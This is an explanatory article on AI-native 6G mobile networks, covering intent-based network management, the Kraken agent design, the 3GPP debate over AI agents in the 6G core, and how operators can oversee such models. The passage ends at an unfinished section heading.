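# Cognitive 6G networks and the oversight of AI models deployed at network scale

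## Mobile networks, 6G and what a cognitive network is

A cognitive network is a communications network that observes its own state, learns from what it observes, and decides and acts to meet goals that people set. Equipment makers, standards bodies and operators (the companies that run mobile networks, such as T-Mobile or China Mobile) are designing the sixth generation of mobile networks, 6G, so that AI models can do much of this work. They expect to finish the first 6G specifications in early 2029 and to open the first commercial networks around 2030. A large operator has tens of thousands of base stations, and many of them may run copies of the same model at once. A fault in that model, or a bad interaction between several models, could cut off millions of people, including people trying to call an ambulance.

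### One phone call, from handset to core

Besides the phones, a mobile network has three parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and software that link phones to the network by radio. The core network authenticates users, sets up sessions and routes traffic. The transport network, mostly fibre and microwave links, connects the two.

Suppose that a woman on a bus phones a friend. When she switched on her phone, it registered with the network, and the core checked the secret key on her SIM card and recorded her approximate location. Since then the phone has measured the signals of nearby cells (a cell is the area that one base station, or one of its antennas, covers) and stayed on one that it receives well. When she presses "call", the phone sends a short burst to the base station, which assigns it a time slot and a band of frequencies. The request then goes to the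 core, where each software component, or network function, has a defined job. One keeps track of where phones are, another sets up sessions, and another forwards the traffic. The core looks up the friend's last known area, and the base stations there broadcast a signal to which his phone responds. The core then picks a path for the two voices, which in 4G and 5G travel as data packets, like a web page.

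Once her phone is connected, the base station has to maintain the call. All the phones in the cell share its frequencies, so it decides which of them may send in each time slot. It also sets each phone's transmit power. Her phone's signal must be strong enough for the base station to pick it out of the noise, but too much power interferes with other phones and drains her battery. As the bus moves, the phone reports how well it receives the neighbouring cells, and the base station uses these reports to decide when to hand the call over to the next one. A late handover drops the call, and an early one can send it back and forth between two cells.

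These are typical times in 4G and 5G networks:

| Decision | Where it happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Which phone may send, and on which frequencies | Base station | 1 millisecond or less |
| How much power a phone uses | Base station and phone | About 1 millisecond to tens of milliseconds |
| Which cell serves the phone | Base station, from the phone's measurements | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
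| Which route the packets take | Core and transport network | Up to a few seconds |
| Which equipment to switch off to save energy | Network management | Seconds or longer |

AI models that take over such decisions must meet the same time limits. *A Task-Driven Design Approach for 6G AI-Native Architecture* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows milliseconds or even microseconds for AI tasks close to the radio link, such as estimating the state of the radio channel, and seconds for energy saving, resource allocation and routing. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light, and in that time a base station with one-millisecond slots completes 250 rounds of scheduling.

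Software has therefore made the fast decisions for decades. A conventional handover rule might move a call when the neighbouring cell's signal has been twice as strong for 300 milliseconds. An engineer can read that rule, predict what it will do and change the numbers. A model trained on data contains no such rule, and Wang and colleagues described many of these models as black boxes whose predictions are hard to interpret. They saw a conflict between this and the need for networks to be highly reliable and predictable.

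### From the "knowledge plane" to a goal for 6G

The idea of a network that manages itself is older than 6G. In 2003 David Clark, one of the architects of the internet, and several colleagues proposed a "knowledge plane", a layer of software across the whole internet that would collect observations from its parts and reason about them. Thomas, Friend and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Networks*, regarded this as perhaps the first mention of a cognitive network. Clark's network would assemble itself from high-level instructions, rearrange itself when requirements changed, notice when something went wrong, and "automatically fix a detected problem or explain why it cannot do so".

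Thomas and his colleagues at Virginia Tech had published their own definition in 2005, the one later writers took up. They defined a cognitive network as one with a process that can "perceive current network conditions, and then plan, decide and act on those conditions". The network learns from the results and takes account of end-to-end goals, meaning goals for the whole path that data travels. They set a low standard for "cognitive", which many simple kinds of learning meet, and cared more about the end-to-end goals.

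In their example, a sender can reach a destination through either of two relays. Ordinary software compares only the first hops and picks the relay with the more reliable link, ignoring the rest of the path. A cognitive process collects observations from every node and compares the complete paths. If a second sender also chooses the better relay and congests it, the cognitive process can respond without receiving a report of the congestion. It detects that both senders' throughput has fallen, infers from past cases that there may be a problem, and moves some traffic to another relay.

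This distinguishes a cognitive network from a cognitive radio, an earlier idea of the engineer Joseph Mitola, in which a single radio adjusts itself to benefit its own user. It also distinguishes a cognitive network from software that tunes one part of a network at a time. Such software has no memory, so it repeats a bad response whenever the same inputs recur, and separate adjustments can trigger each other in loops. Thomas and colleagues expected a cognitive network to avoid these loops by weighing all the goals jointly. But they allowed for several decision-making elements in one network, ranging from fully cooperative to selfish, and selfish elements are not guaranteed to weigh the goals jointly. They also warned that optimising one element without end-to-end goals could have undesired consequences, and that a static, predictable wired network might not benefit enough from cognition to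 justify using it.

This remained mostly a research topic for years, but by 2021 the equipment maker Ericsson had made it a company goal for 2030. Kinney (2021) reported in *What are cognitive networks?* that Ericsson's technology chief, Erik Ekudden, hoped to have networks by then that "will learn, reason and act on business intent almost autonomously". An intent is a formal statement of what the network should achieve, without specifying how. Ekudden named human trust in AI systems as a big step towards this goal. The industry also expects 6G to arrive in 2030, and work on 6G and cognitive networks has largely merged.

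### Cognitive, AI-native and autonomous

"Cognitive", "AI-native" and "autonomous" describe different things, though writers on 6G often use them interchangeably. "Cognitive" describes how a network decides, which is by observing, learning and pursuing goals for the whole network. "AI-native" describes how engineers build it, with AI models as working parts from the first design onwards. "Autonomous" describes how much work is left for people. A task run entirely on fixed scripts with no staff involved would be autonomous but not cognitive. A network with learned models built into every part would be AI-native but not fully autonomous if an engineer still had to approve each change.

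"AI-native" has no agreed definition. Ericsson's definition, quoted by Wang and colleagues, requires "trustworthy" AI that is a natural part of how a system works, from design to maintenance. When Sbeglia Nin asked companies what the term meant in *What is AI-native 6G?*, they were clearest that it excludes AI as an add-on or an afterthought, but otherwise they emphasised different things. Kailem Anderson of the network software company Blue Planet described AI in the chips, protocols and software, so that the network repairs and organises itself. Ronnie Vasishta of the chip maker Nvidia emphasised constant readjustment to surroundings such as weather and reflections from buildings. Wang and colleagues reported that China's 6G promotion group also includes selling AI services to outside customers, which is a separate business from running the network well.

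3GPP, the body in which operators and equipment makers write the technical specifications for mobile networks, has also made clear that 6G will be AI-native, according to *AI Native 6G System Architecture* (Brown and Brown, 2026). But *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* (Tomás, 2026) reports that in October 2026 3GPP was still studying whether to put AI inside the existing kinds of network function, in a separate AI domain, or in a design based on agents, meaning software that plans and takes actions towards a goal. A regulator or customer can therefore learn very little from the term "AI-native" alone about which decisions a model makes.

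Autonomy has a more definite scale. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, assigns a level by checking whether people or software do each of five things: carry out actions, monitor, analyse, decide, and set goals. Its six levels are:

- Level 0, manual: people do all the work, with tools that only help them monitor.
- Level 1, assisted: software carries out single repetitive steps that people have set up.
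- Level 2, partial autonomy: software runs closed loops (repeating cycles of measuring, deciding and acting without a person in between) for some equipment, under rules that people wrote beforehand.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: software senses changes as they happen and adjusts one area of the network to them, within limits that people set.
- Level 4, high autonomy: software predicts problems and decides across several areas of the network, while people set goals and supervise.
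- Level 5, full autonomy: software runs every service in every area, through its whole life, without people.

An operator can be at different levels for different tasks, and operators now publish their scores. A high score means that people do little of the work, but it does not show whether they could find out afterwards what the software did.

### The ITU framework and the 6G timetable

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is one of two bodies that shape 6G. It sets the aims for each generation of mobile networks and evaluates the candidate radio technologies submitted to it. Its 2023 framework for 6G, Recommendation M.2160, officially calls 6G IMT-2030 and describes six usage scenarios. In Wang and colleagues' summary, three extend what 5G already offers: immersive communication, massive communication (very large numbers of connected devices) and hyper-reliable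 communication with very short delays. The three new scenarios are coverage everywhere, sensing by radio, and "AI and communication".

In that last scenario, the network mainly serves AI applications, for instance by supporting automated driving or taking heavy computation off a device. The recommendation also names "ubiquitous intelligence" as one of four aims that apply to all the scenarios, and lists AI-related capabilities such as distributed learning and running models inside the network. It gives example figures for many other capabilities, such as a delay of 0.1 to 1 millisecond over the radio link, but none for the AI-related ones.

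The ITU's reach is also limited to radio. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) explains that 3GPP did not submit its 5G core specifications to the ITU and probably will not submit those for the 6G core either. Instead, it passes them to regional bodies such as ETSI in Europe and ATIS in North America, and the specifications have no legal standing until such bodies adopt them. The companies in 3GPP are therefore the first to decide what place AI has in the core.

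3GPP publishes its work in numbered releases. In *3GPP Release 20* (2026), the slides from an ATIS webinar in April, Puneet Jain, who chairs 3GPP's system architecture group, described the 6G part of Release 20 as studies only. Release 21 will contain the first 6G specifications. 3GPP's *Highlights* (2025) describes three stages of work on a release. Stage 1 defines what the system must do, Stage 2 defines the architecture that makes it possible, and Stage 3 defines the protocols, the exact rules by which the parts exchange messages. Each stage ends in a "freeze", after which the groups mostly make corrections.

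In June 2026, at a meeting in Singapore, 3GPP approved the remaining dates for Release 21:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Stage 1 freeze: service requirements |
| March 2028 | Checkpoint: 80% of the architecture ready |
| June 2028 | Stage 2 freeze: architecture, including the place of AI in the core |
| December 2028 | Stage 3 freeze: protocols |
| March 2029 | Freeze of the exact message formats and software interfaces |

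Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* puts the first commercial systems in 2030. The freezes fix what equipment makers build and are not launch dates, as Mercer (2026) pointed out in *6G standards take shape while 5G investment continues*. Some companies worried that only one round of working-group meetings falls in the last quarter before March 2029 and suggested June instead, according to Kheirkhah's (2026) *6G Progress Report* for the operators' association GSMA.

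In late 2026, most 6G work is still at the study stage. 3GPP has finished its study of what 6G should offer, a 585-page document with 212 use cases, and in March 2026 it approved the first work item for a 6G specification, on service requirements. Microwave Journal (2026) reported that 3GPP's study of radio requirements followed in June. The architecture study, which covers 24 key issues, two of them about AI, should end in March 2027. According to Microwave Journal, the studies of core-network protocols run until September 2027, so they overlap with the writing of Release 21. No 6G network is in service, and any AI that operators use today runs in 4G and 5G networks.

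### What oversight requires

Oversight of an AI model in a network means being able to see what the model did, find out why, stop it, and show all this to an outsider. Suppose a model controls handovers and the woman on the bus loses her call. To see what happened, the operator needs a record of which version of which model moved the call, when, and to which cell. To find out why, its engineers need to know which measurements led to that choice. To stop the model, they need a fallback, a conventional rule that takes over without dropping everyone else's calls. To satisfy a regulator, the operator needs an audit trail, a set of records that lets someone outside the company reconstruct the decision, including who had authorised the model to make it.

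An operator can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a complete log may not show why a model made a decision, and staff can switch off a model that nobody understands. The speed of a decision also limits how people can oversee it. A person can approve each change to a route or an energy-saving plan (a human in the loop), or supervise and step in when needed (a human on the loop). Neither is possible within a one-millisecond slot, where people can only set limits beforehand, rely on automatic monitors to trigger the fallback, and study the records later.

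With one-millisecond slots, a base station goes through 86.4 million rounds of scheduling a day, and an operator with 20,000 base stations goes through about 1.7 trillion. The operator cannot keep all the records, so someone has to decide in advance which ones an investigator might need.

The 6G specifications could make some of this compulsory. Kheirkhah counted 22 variants of possible solutions under the heading "AI for 6G" in the architecture study. Their subjects include monitoring model performance and letting the operator control how much autonomy models have. The variants were still options in the spring of 2026, and the architecture that will include or omit them does not freeze until June 2028.

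## Ericsson's design: a network that is given goals instead of instructions

In two blog posts of January 2022, Ericsson explained how it hoped to reach Ekudden's goal. The first, *Cognitive networks – an introduction and outlook for the future*, defined an intent as a "formal specification of all expectations including requirements, goals and constraints" for a technical system. For example, an intent might require a base station to use 20% less energy at night while video calls stay smooth, with a measurable definition of "smooth". The software would then work out what to switch off, instead of following an instruction such as "switch off the third antenna at midnight".

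The researchers wrote that an autonomous network needs "a certain level of freedom to choose its actions". They expected staff to guide its learning and decisions at first, and eventually only to supervise it. Engineers would then control the network mainly through the goals they write, so a mistake in a goal would matter as much as a wrong setting does today.

### How an intent manager works

An intent manager is software that receives the intents for one part of a network and tries to keep them fulfilled. Niemöller, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *Creating autonomous networks with intent-based closed loops*, described one that Ericsson had built as a proof of concept. It works in a loop:

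1. **Receive.** An intent arrives from a person or from another intent manager, with a formula for the penalty if the network misses it.
2. **Measure.** The software collects the measurements that the intent requires, such as delay or lost packets.
3. **Compare.** It checks these against the requirements and raises an "issue" wherever the network falls short.
4. **Propose.** One or more agents suggest actions. An agent can follow rules that an engineer wrote or use a model trained on past data.
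5. **Predict.** Other agents estimate how each action would affect all the measurements, including those that are currently fine. They can use experts' rules, a trained model or a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the network.
6. **Choose.** The software adds up the penalties it expects after each action. It approves an action only if the total will not rise, so it may reject every proposal.
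7. **Act.** It changes the configuration, or sends intents of its own to managers at a lower level.
8. **Report.** It informs the sender whether the network meets the intent. If repeated attempts fail, it reports that it cannot fulfil the intent.

Niemöller and colleagues gave an example with two services. The first is for video calls, and 80% of its users should get a quality score above 4 out of 5. The penalty for missing this target is 10 points. The operator then adds a service for devices that need short delays. For 99% of them, delay should stay below 50 milliseconds and packet loss below 0.1%, and the penalty for missing this target is 1 point. The new service takes capacity from the video calls, whose quality drops below the target, so the total penalty is 10.

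An agent proposes giving the video traffic priority. Another agent predicts that the low-delay service will then lose too many packets. The penalty would fall from 10 to 1, so the intent manager approves the action. The customers of the low-delay service now get worse service than the operator asked for, although every component has worked correctly. Because the penalties of 10 and 1 determined which customers' service fell short, anyone who reviews the decision needs to know who set those numbers and why.

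A fixed penalty is the same for a slight miss and a complete failure, so the 2022 design also allowed penalties that grow with the size of the miss. *Autonomous networks with multi-layer, intent-based operation* (Niemöller, Silvander and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea to utility functions, which assign a value to every possible result. If the target is 100 milliseconds, a delay of 110 might be a small inconvenience for one service and a serious disruption for another, and a utility function can represent that difference. Utility functions also let the software trade off different kinds of goals, such as energy saving and user experience.

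### From a business goal to the radio, transport and core networks

A base station cannot apply a business goal directly, so intent managers at several levels translate it. In another example from Niemöller and colleagues, an operator wants a cost-efficient video service for its "silver" customers. The manager at the business level works out where these customers are and what picture quality and availability they should have, then passes these requirements on as a new intent. The manager at the service level chooses the software components and their locations, and sets limits on delay and bandwidth for each. Managers below it assign processors, memory and storage. Each translation adds decisions that whoever wrote the original intent may never see. In this example, software or a policy determines what picture quality "cost-efficient" allows.

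The translation is calculated differently for each type of requirement. Delays add up along the path, so the radio, transport and core networks each get a share of the total allowed delay. The slowest part limits the speed of the whole path, so every part must reach the full speed target. Availabilities multiply if the parts fail independently, so if each of the three parts works 99.9% of the time, the whole path works about 99.7% of the time.

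A team at Ericsson automated this translation in a prototype called Condense, which it described in December 2025. Condense manages network slices, virtual networks that share equipment but have their own portions of its capacity. The team took its targets for a premium mobile broadband service from an operator in Asia. The service should average at least 500 megabits per second, with an average delay of at most 100 milliseconds. Condense has one intent manager for the whole service and one each for the radio, transport and core networks. Each manager uses four agents, for a total of 16.

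In the main test, Condense forecast that the premium service would reach only 302 megabits per second, with a delay of 108.8 milliseconds. It then took these steps:

- The service manager divided the 100 milliseconds into 40 for the radio network, 30 for transport and 30 for the core. It required 500 megabits per second from each.
- The radio manager gave the premium service a higher priority and raised its share of the radio capacity to 17%. The slice had started with 10%.
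- The transport manager moved premium traffic into a better class and limited the speed of the normal broadband service.
- The core manager added computing capacity for the premium service.

Before acting, each of the three lower managers tested its plan on a mathematical model of queues, which estimates how long packets wait as traffic grows. The team reported that all four managers met their targets. Condense can also redivide a target when one part of the network fails to meet its share. In one run it moved 10 milliseconds of the allowance from the radio network to transport. The whole process takes minutes, which is fast enough for adjusting slices but far too slow for scheduling phones.

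The team tested this in simulation, with one cell site, one switch and traffic data from a real operator, and named a real testbed as the next step. The results show that software can translate an intent into individual settings, but not how the method performs with thousands of cells or when the queue model is wrong.

Condense is easier to inspect than most learned models. Its proposal agents use AI planning, which searches for a sequence of actions whose conditions and effects engineers have written down. The plans are lists of two to four named steps, which an engineer can read and question. For example, an engineer might question the effect on normal broadband customers, because Condense slowed their service to help the premium customers, and only the premium service had targets for speed and delay in this test.

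### A requirement that nobody wrote down

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A suburb has 20 identical cells with overlapping coverage, and on a weekday evening its residents use 57% of the cells' combined capacity. The operator has given the intent manager two intents: to keep video delay below 100 milliseconds (weight 0.6) and to cut energy use by 24% (weight 0.4).

The software scores each intent from 0 to 1. The delay score is 1 for delays up to 100 milliseconds and falls gradually for longer ones. The energy score is the fraction of the 24% cut that an action achieves. The total is 0.6 times the delay score plus 0.4 times the energy score.

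| Action | Predicted delay | Delay score | Energy saved | Energy score | Total | Free capacity in the cells still on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all cells on | 60 ms | 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 43% |
| A: switch off 4 cells | 70 ms | 1.0 | 12% | 0.5 | 0.80 | 29% |
| B: switch off 8 cells | 104 ms | 0.9 | 24% | 1.0 | **0.94** | 5% |

The intent manager chooses B because the extra energy saving outweighs a delay 4 milliseconds over the target. The last column does not affect the choice, since neither intent covers free capacity. The operator's engineers had always kept some in reserve for emergencies, but nobody thought to write this down.

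Later that evening a coach overturns on the main road, and hundreds of people call for ambulances or phone their families. The cells could have carried many of these calls under A, but under B they are almost full, and calls fail until the other eight cells restart. The outcome would probably be milder in a real network, where emergency calls normally get priority. But they get it because engineers made it an explicit requirement.

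Adding the missing requirement may not be enough. Suppose the operator adds a third intent, to keep at least 25% of capacity free, and gives it a weight of 0.1. B is the only action that fails it. A's total rises to 0.90 and the total for leaving all cells on rises to 0.70, but B still wins with 0.94. The weight would have to exceed 0.14 to change the choice. A fixed limit works better here because the software would reject any action that leaves less than 25% free, including B, regardless of its score.

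Ericsson's researchers recognised part of this problem in 2022. They wanted formal languages for intents because ordinary language is ambiguous and its meaning, they wrote in their first post, "often depends on implicit assumptions". A formal language makes clear what the operator wrote but cannot supply what the operator left out, and both intents in the example were already precise.

A bad solution can also spread. In a brochure for its intent-based product, Ericsson says that once a solution achieves the desired outcome, the system "learns" it and applies it across the network. Measured against the two intents, B succeeded on every evening without an accident, so the system might well repeat it in other suburbs.

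### Kraken: agents in every part of the network

In March 2026 two academics, Akyildiz and Bilen (2026), proposed a more ambitious version of the vision in *Kraken*. Their 6G design has three layers, or "planes". The infrastructure plane contains the radio, scheduling and routing functions. The agent plane contains AI agents in phones, base stations, local servers and the core. The knowledge plane, whose name recalls Clark's 2003 proposal, holds the operator's goals and a shared store of facts and predictions. Each item in the store has a source, a confidence level and a validity period.

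*The Network That Thinks* (Akyildiz and Bilen, 2026), a shorter magazine version, explains the four stages of an agent's work. The agent turns raw measurements into a description of the situation (perception) and links this to what it and other agents already know (memory). It then simulates possible futures with a "world model", a learned model of how the network behaves (planning), and changes the network's settings (action).

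Much of this resembles Ericsson's loop, but Kraken's network would also treat data according to its importance for a task. If a car and a roadside unit exchange data, for example, the predicted path of a pedestrian would get stronger protection against errors than background video. Agents would also run on phones, and what those agents may request from the core is now in dispute at 3GPP. Neighbouring agents would negotiate, and if they could not agree within a set number of rounds, they would pass the dispute to an agent with a wider view of the network.

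Kraken also has a mathematical method for keeping thousands of agents in line with the operator's goals. In simplified form, each agent tries to maximise

*chance that its own task succeeds − λ₁ × (breach of limit 1) − λ₂ × (breach of limit 2) − …*

The limits might concern energy use or fairness between users. Each λ sets the penalty for breaking one limit. If the network as a whole keeps using too much energy, agents at a higher level raise the energy penalty, and all the local agents use less. Akyildiz and Bilen call the mismatch between local decisions and the operator's goals "goal alignment error", and want networks to measure and control it. Measuring it could reveal an agent that pursues its own task in ways that harm the network. That would not have helped in the suburb, where the action served the written goals well but those goals were incomplete.

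The two authors wrote that thousands of models may run across millions of devices in a 6G network, "making manual oversight infeasible", so their design relies mainly on automatic checks. Before an agent's command takes effect, conventional software compares it with a safe range set by 3GPP specifications and the operator's policies. Operators test new model versions in a digital twin and can return to an older version if performance drops. Large general-purpose models stay out of the real-time loops and only supply background predictions. New agents start in "shadow mode", in which they make predictions but control nothing.

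Nobody has yet built a complete Kraken system. Akyildiz and Bilen cite figures such as a 70–85% cut in the data that self-driving cars must upload. Their introduction presents these figures as their own early results, but their case studies attribute them to earlier literature on the separate techniques. They also state that the pricing method has "formal convergence guarantees", meaning that the agents' decisions will stabilize, but they later list convergence as an open problem when messages arrive late or agents see only part of the network. Both conditions are normal in a mobile network. They are now building a simulator to compare Kraken with existing methods.

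### The case for intents, and the objection

The main argument for intents is scale. An operator with 20,000 base stations and 500 adjustable settings on each would have 10 million values to maintain, and the best values change with the traffic. Ericsson's researchers argued that the growing number and variety of services would make today's partly automated operation impossible. Fixed rules help only in situations that engineers foresaw, whereas an intent manager can look for a new solution when conditions change.

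Goals are also easier to review than settings. A regulator who reads "video delay below 100 milliseconds, weight 0.6" can ask why video has that weight and why the list omits emergency calls. That regulator could learn little from 10 million settings. The suburb's operator might have found its mistake this way if it had asked someone outside the team to read the two intents.

The objection is that the network's freedom to choose makes intents useful but also makes its actions harder to predict than those set by a fixed rule. The action that follows from an intent depends on the measurements at that moment, the available proposals, the predictions and the weights, so an operator can approve every intent and still be surprised by what the network does.

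Ericsson has been optimistic about such surprises. Niemöller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a network with utility functions and good predictions can "always find sensible solutions", even in situations its designers never considered. Ericsson's *Intent-driven networks*, a brochure for operators, argues that rules are not enough when goals compete and that people must apply "a degree of common sense". It presents utility functions as a network's equivalent of common sense. But a utility function contains only the values someone put into it. An engineer with common sense would have worried about the suburb's 5% reserve without a written rule. A language model that helps staff write intents might also raise the issue of emergency calls, which would leave fewer such gaps, though some could remain.

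Ericsson's answer has become more concrete over time. In 2022 its researchers asked for AI that can explain its actions, obeys the law and consults people when necessary. Johnston, Niemöller and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous network operations*, set out specific controls:

- **Levels of freedom.** The operator decides whether the software may only observe, recommend actions, act after approval, or act alone.
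- **Intervention.** Staff can approve or override actions in sensitive areas, and can pause the automation or reverse what it has done.
- **Explanations.** A panel shows why the system acted, what alternatives it had and how confident it is.
- **Limits.** The operator sets boundaries to prevent one failure from causing others. The software tries changes on a small part of the network first and undoes them automatically if results are poor.

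These controls would have helped the suburb to different degrees. An engineer would have had time to review B before approving it, but would have had to notice the small reserve, and a panel that explains B in terms of delay and energy might not show it. A trial on a few cells would probably not have exposed the problem, because accidents are rare. A lower limit on free capacity would have stopped B at once. Someone still has to think of that limit, but the operator can write it once and apply it to every intent.

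It is less clear who is responsible for the models. In its second post of 2022, *Cognitive networks – towards an end-to-end 6G architecture*, Ericsson asked who owns and answers for a model that a supplier trains at an operator's site with the operator's data, and what happens when several suppliers train a model together. It suggested that suppliers could work in protected areas inside the operator's premises, much like embassies. That settles where the training takes place but only partly answers who is responsible.

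Intents have moved from research into products. Computer Weekly's *Ericsson intros AI-powered premium 5G intent-based operations* reported a proof of concept at Digital Nasional Berhad, a Malaysian company whose 5G network serves several operators. The system used network slicing to support all the operators at once, and it automated configuration work that staff had done by hand. In June 2026 Ericsson published a broader design. According to de Looper (2026), in *Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack*, its agents can handle customer journeys, pricing and network changes from a single intent. An omission in such an intent could affect customers' bills as well as their calls.

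## The 3GPP dispute over AI agents in the 6G core

In Ericsson's design, intents come from the operator's staff or from another intent manager. 3GPP is studying whether phones and outside applications should also be able to send intents to the core network, and whether AI agents should run inside the core to carry them out. Every connection depends on the core, so a faulty agent there could affect customers across a whole country. Where the agents run also affects how easily staff can switch them off.

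### Key Issue 18

3GPP calls this question Key Issue 18 of its architecture study (TR 23.801-01). GSMA's *6G Progress Report May 2026* (2026) lists the points that the study has to examine. They include:

- fulfilling requests from phones and applications, with or without an intent
- letting AI assemble parts of standard procedures into new sequences
- closed loops and machine learning inside the core
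- monitoring the performance of everything in the core that uses AI
- operators' control over AI, with adjustable levels of autonomy and the option to use none
- roaming between networks that use AI and networks that do not

In a 2025 draft of the study's scope, 3GPP delegates kept the word "agent" broad. They described an agent as software that achieves a goal for someone else, "autonomously or not", and added that the term "does not imply any specific solution".

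Companies submitted 48 papers on Key Issue 18 to a meeting in Goa in February 2026. Huawei, SK Telecom and Google merged them into one draft, 3GPP's *KI#18* (2026), which lists the options without choosing between them. The working group then rearranged and renumbered the options. In February, "Variant 18.1" meant keeping AI outside the core, but by April it meant putting agents inside it. Anyone comparing the papers therefore has to match variants by content rather than number.

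### A request for a remote-controlled vehicle

Suppose a pharmacist uses her phone to steer a small delivery vehicle to a clinic, watching video from its camera. The trip takes 20 minutes at 15 km/h. The camera uploads 10 megabits per second, and the video must arrive within 50 milliseconds for her to steer safely.

In a 5G network, a user's app can request only services the operator has already defined. The core checks her subscription and sets up the session by a fixed procedure. In 6G, her phone might instead send an intent, such as keeping the link to a vehicle steady until it reaches a clinic.

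The companies disagree about how freely a phone may word such a request. According to the February draft, Huawei and China Mobile were among those that proposed accepting free-form content, while NTT Docomo and Toyota wanted fixed fields with fixed values. An agent reading a free-form request has to decide how much delay still counts as "steady", whereas fixed fields require the app to state the 50 milliseconds, so an investigator can later check whether the network met that limit.

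### Agents inside the core

Shuang and Menghan (2026), in *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network*, described this design for the IETF, the body that develops the internet's protocols. Shuang works for the equipment maker ZTE and Menghan for China Telecom. With the components they describe, the pharmacist's request could take this path:

1. An access function checks that her phone may send intents and forwards the request to a central agent, the planner.
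2. The planner splits the request into tasks, such as setting up a session with a short delay and reserving capacity along the route.
3. It searches a repository for agents and tools that can do these tasks. A tool is an operation of a network function that an agent can call, with a description of its inputs and outputs.
4. A governance function audits the plan and converts the agent's decisions into standard requests.
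5. Other agents, the executors, carry out the tasks. A bridging function authorises each call and translates it for the existing network functions.
6. The planner monitors the link until the trip ends.

The existing functions still connect the vehicle, but the agents choose which functions to use, in what order and with what settings. 3GPP is studying how much freedom to give the agents. They might be limited to starting complete standard procedures, either directly or packaged as tools, or they might be allowed to combine tools into sequences that no specification contains.

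New sequences are much harder to oversee than standard procedures, each of which an operator can test in a laboratory before launch. Agents that can choose from 30 tools can form about 17 million sequences of five different tools, and nobody can test them all. The February draft includes proposals that would rule out many of these. Huawei suggested a template that states what must be true before and after each tool runs, and several companies wanted new sequences to preserve the dependencies between steps. Such rules would prevent an agent from opening a session for a phone before the core had authenticated it.

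### A separate AI domain

The rival design puts the agents in a domain of their own, next to the part of the core that handles data sessions. A translating function joins the two. The same request would then go as follows:

1. AI software on the phone sends the intent to the entry point of the AI domain.
2. Functions in the domain interpret it and decide what the vehicle needs.
3. The translator converts the result into requests that the core already supports, such as a session with a set delay and upload speed.
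4. The core's existing functions carry out these requests by their standard procedures.

In *Shaping the Future of Connectivity*, Kheirkhah (2026) wrote that the core functions in this design remain "deterministic and AI-free". A deterministic function always gives the same result for the same input and state, so engineers can predict its behavior and test it.

Some of the proposals behind this design separate AI from other core functions less strictly. *How the AI domain/AI plane is shaping the new 6G core network* (Brown and Brown, 2026) compares what companies had submitted by April. Nokia's proposal would let core functions optionally contain agents, and the joint proposal from Ericsson, T-Mobile USA and Deutsche Telekom included AI-enabled versions of 5G core functions. An operator with a separate AI domain could therefore still have learned models elsewhere in its core, and a regulator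 would need to ask about both.

An unchanged core also offers little protection against a bad decision that arrives as a valid request. If an agent requests twice the capacity the vehicle needs, the translator can pass on a correctly formed request and the core can grant it. The separation mainly protects against agents crashing or flooding the system with messages, because the core's own procedures can keep running if the translator limits what it lets through.

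### AI inside existing functions, or outside the core

Kheirkhah described a third position, in which the companies put AI into the existing network functions and add no central planner. The function that manages sessions would interpret the pharmacist's request itself and work with the function that tracks the vehicle's location. This avoids dependence on a single planner but spreads the reasoning over several models, possibly from different suppliers. An investigator would have to combine the models' records to reconstruct why the video froze.

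In February, Ericsson, AT&T, T-Mobile USA and Verizon had proposed a fourth option, which was to use AI only outside the core and connect it through existing interfaces. An outside service would turn the pharmacist's wish into an ordinary request, and 3GPP would need to do no further work. In April, Ericsson and T-Mobile USA instead joined Deutsche Telekom in proposing an optional AI domain within the core.

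### Who backs which design, and why

In May 2026, at a meeting in Dalian, the working group approved two of the designs, agents inside the core and a separate AI domain, for further study. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* names the companies behind each. The table also lists the companies that supported the other two positions earlier in the year, according to GSMA and the February draft.

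| Design | Companies and institutes behind it |
|---|---|
| Agents inside the core (May) | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei, ZTE, CATT, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Honor, Futurewei, SK Telecom, LG Uplus, ETRI, IIT Bombay |
| Separate AI domain (May) | Ericsson, Nokia, AT&T, T-Mobile USA, Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, SoftBank, SK Telecom, Apple, Google, Nvidia, Qualcomm |
| AI inside existing functions (April) | InterDigital, IPLOOK, Tejas Networks, LG Electronics, Futurewei, Lenovo, Nvidia, Ofinno |
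| AI outside the core (February) | Ericsson, AT&T, T-Mobile USA, Verizon |

ABI Research described the split in May as one between East and West, with SK Telecom on both sides to keep its options open. The positions were less clear a month earlier, when GSMA listed 29 proposals for dedicated agent functions in the core, including all three that also supported a separate domain.

The best argument for agents inside the core is that they could provide services nobody planned for. Standard procedures cover the needs engineers foresaw, and a new procedure can take years to pass through 3GPP. An agent that can combine the core's functions directly could serve the pharmacist's vehicle today and a surgical robot next year. ABI Research expects such a core to become a programmable platform that operators could sell, coordinating computing and AI as well as connections. Brown and Brown also saw a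 strong technical case for a completely new core. They compared adding AI to a 5G core with building an electric car on a chassis designed for a combustion engine, which works but eventually loses to a purpose-built design.

Supporters of a separate domain can answer that the core is the worst place to experiment. Brown and Brown themselves concluded that 2030 is too early for such a radical change, because operators worked hard to make the 5G core reliable and will not risk its availability. A separate domain lets an operator introduce AI gradually or leave it out. The drawback, according to ABI Research, is that AI might remain one more layer of optimisation and earn operators less.

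Kheirkhah also pointed out a technical difficulty with each design. A separate domain needs new interfaces, which make the network more complex. Agents inside the core would not need those interfaces, but they would have to register and communicate through mechanisms built for deterministic functions. This might restrict what the agents can do, although that restriction could be an advantage for oversight.

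The companies arguing about safety and flexibility also have a commercial interest in the dispute, because they expect to sell or buy the equipment. ABI Research expects an AI-native core to favour suppliers that sell networking, computing and AI software together, which fits the strategies of Chinese suppliers. It described the other camp as wanting to upgrade 5G cores without major investment or disruption. These interests do not make either side's technical arguments wrong.

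### The controls in the February draft

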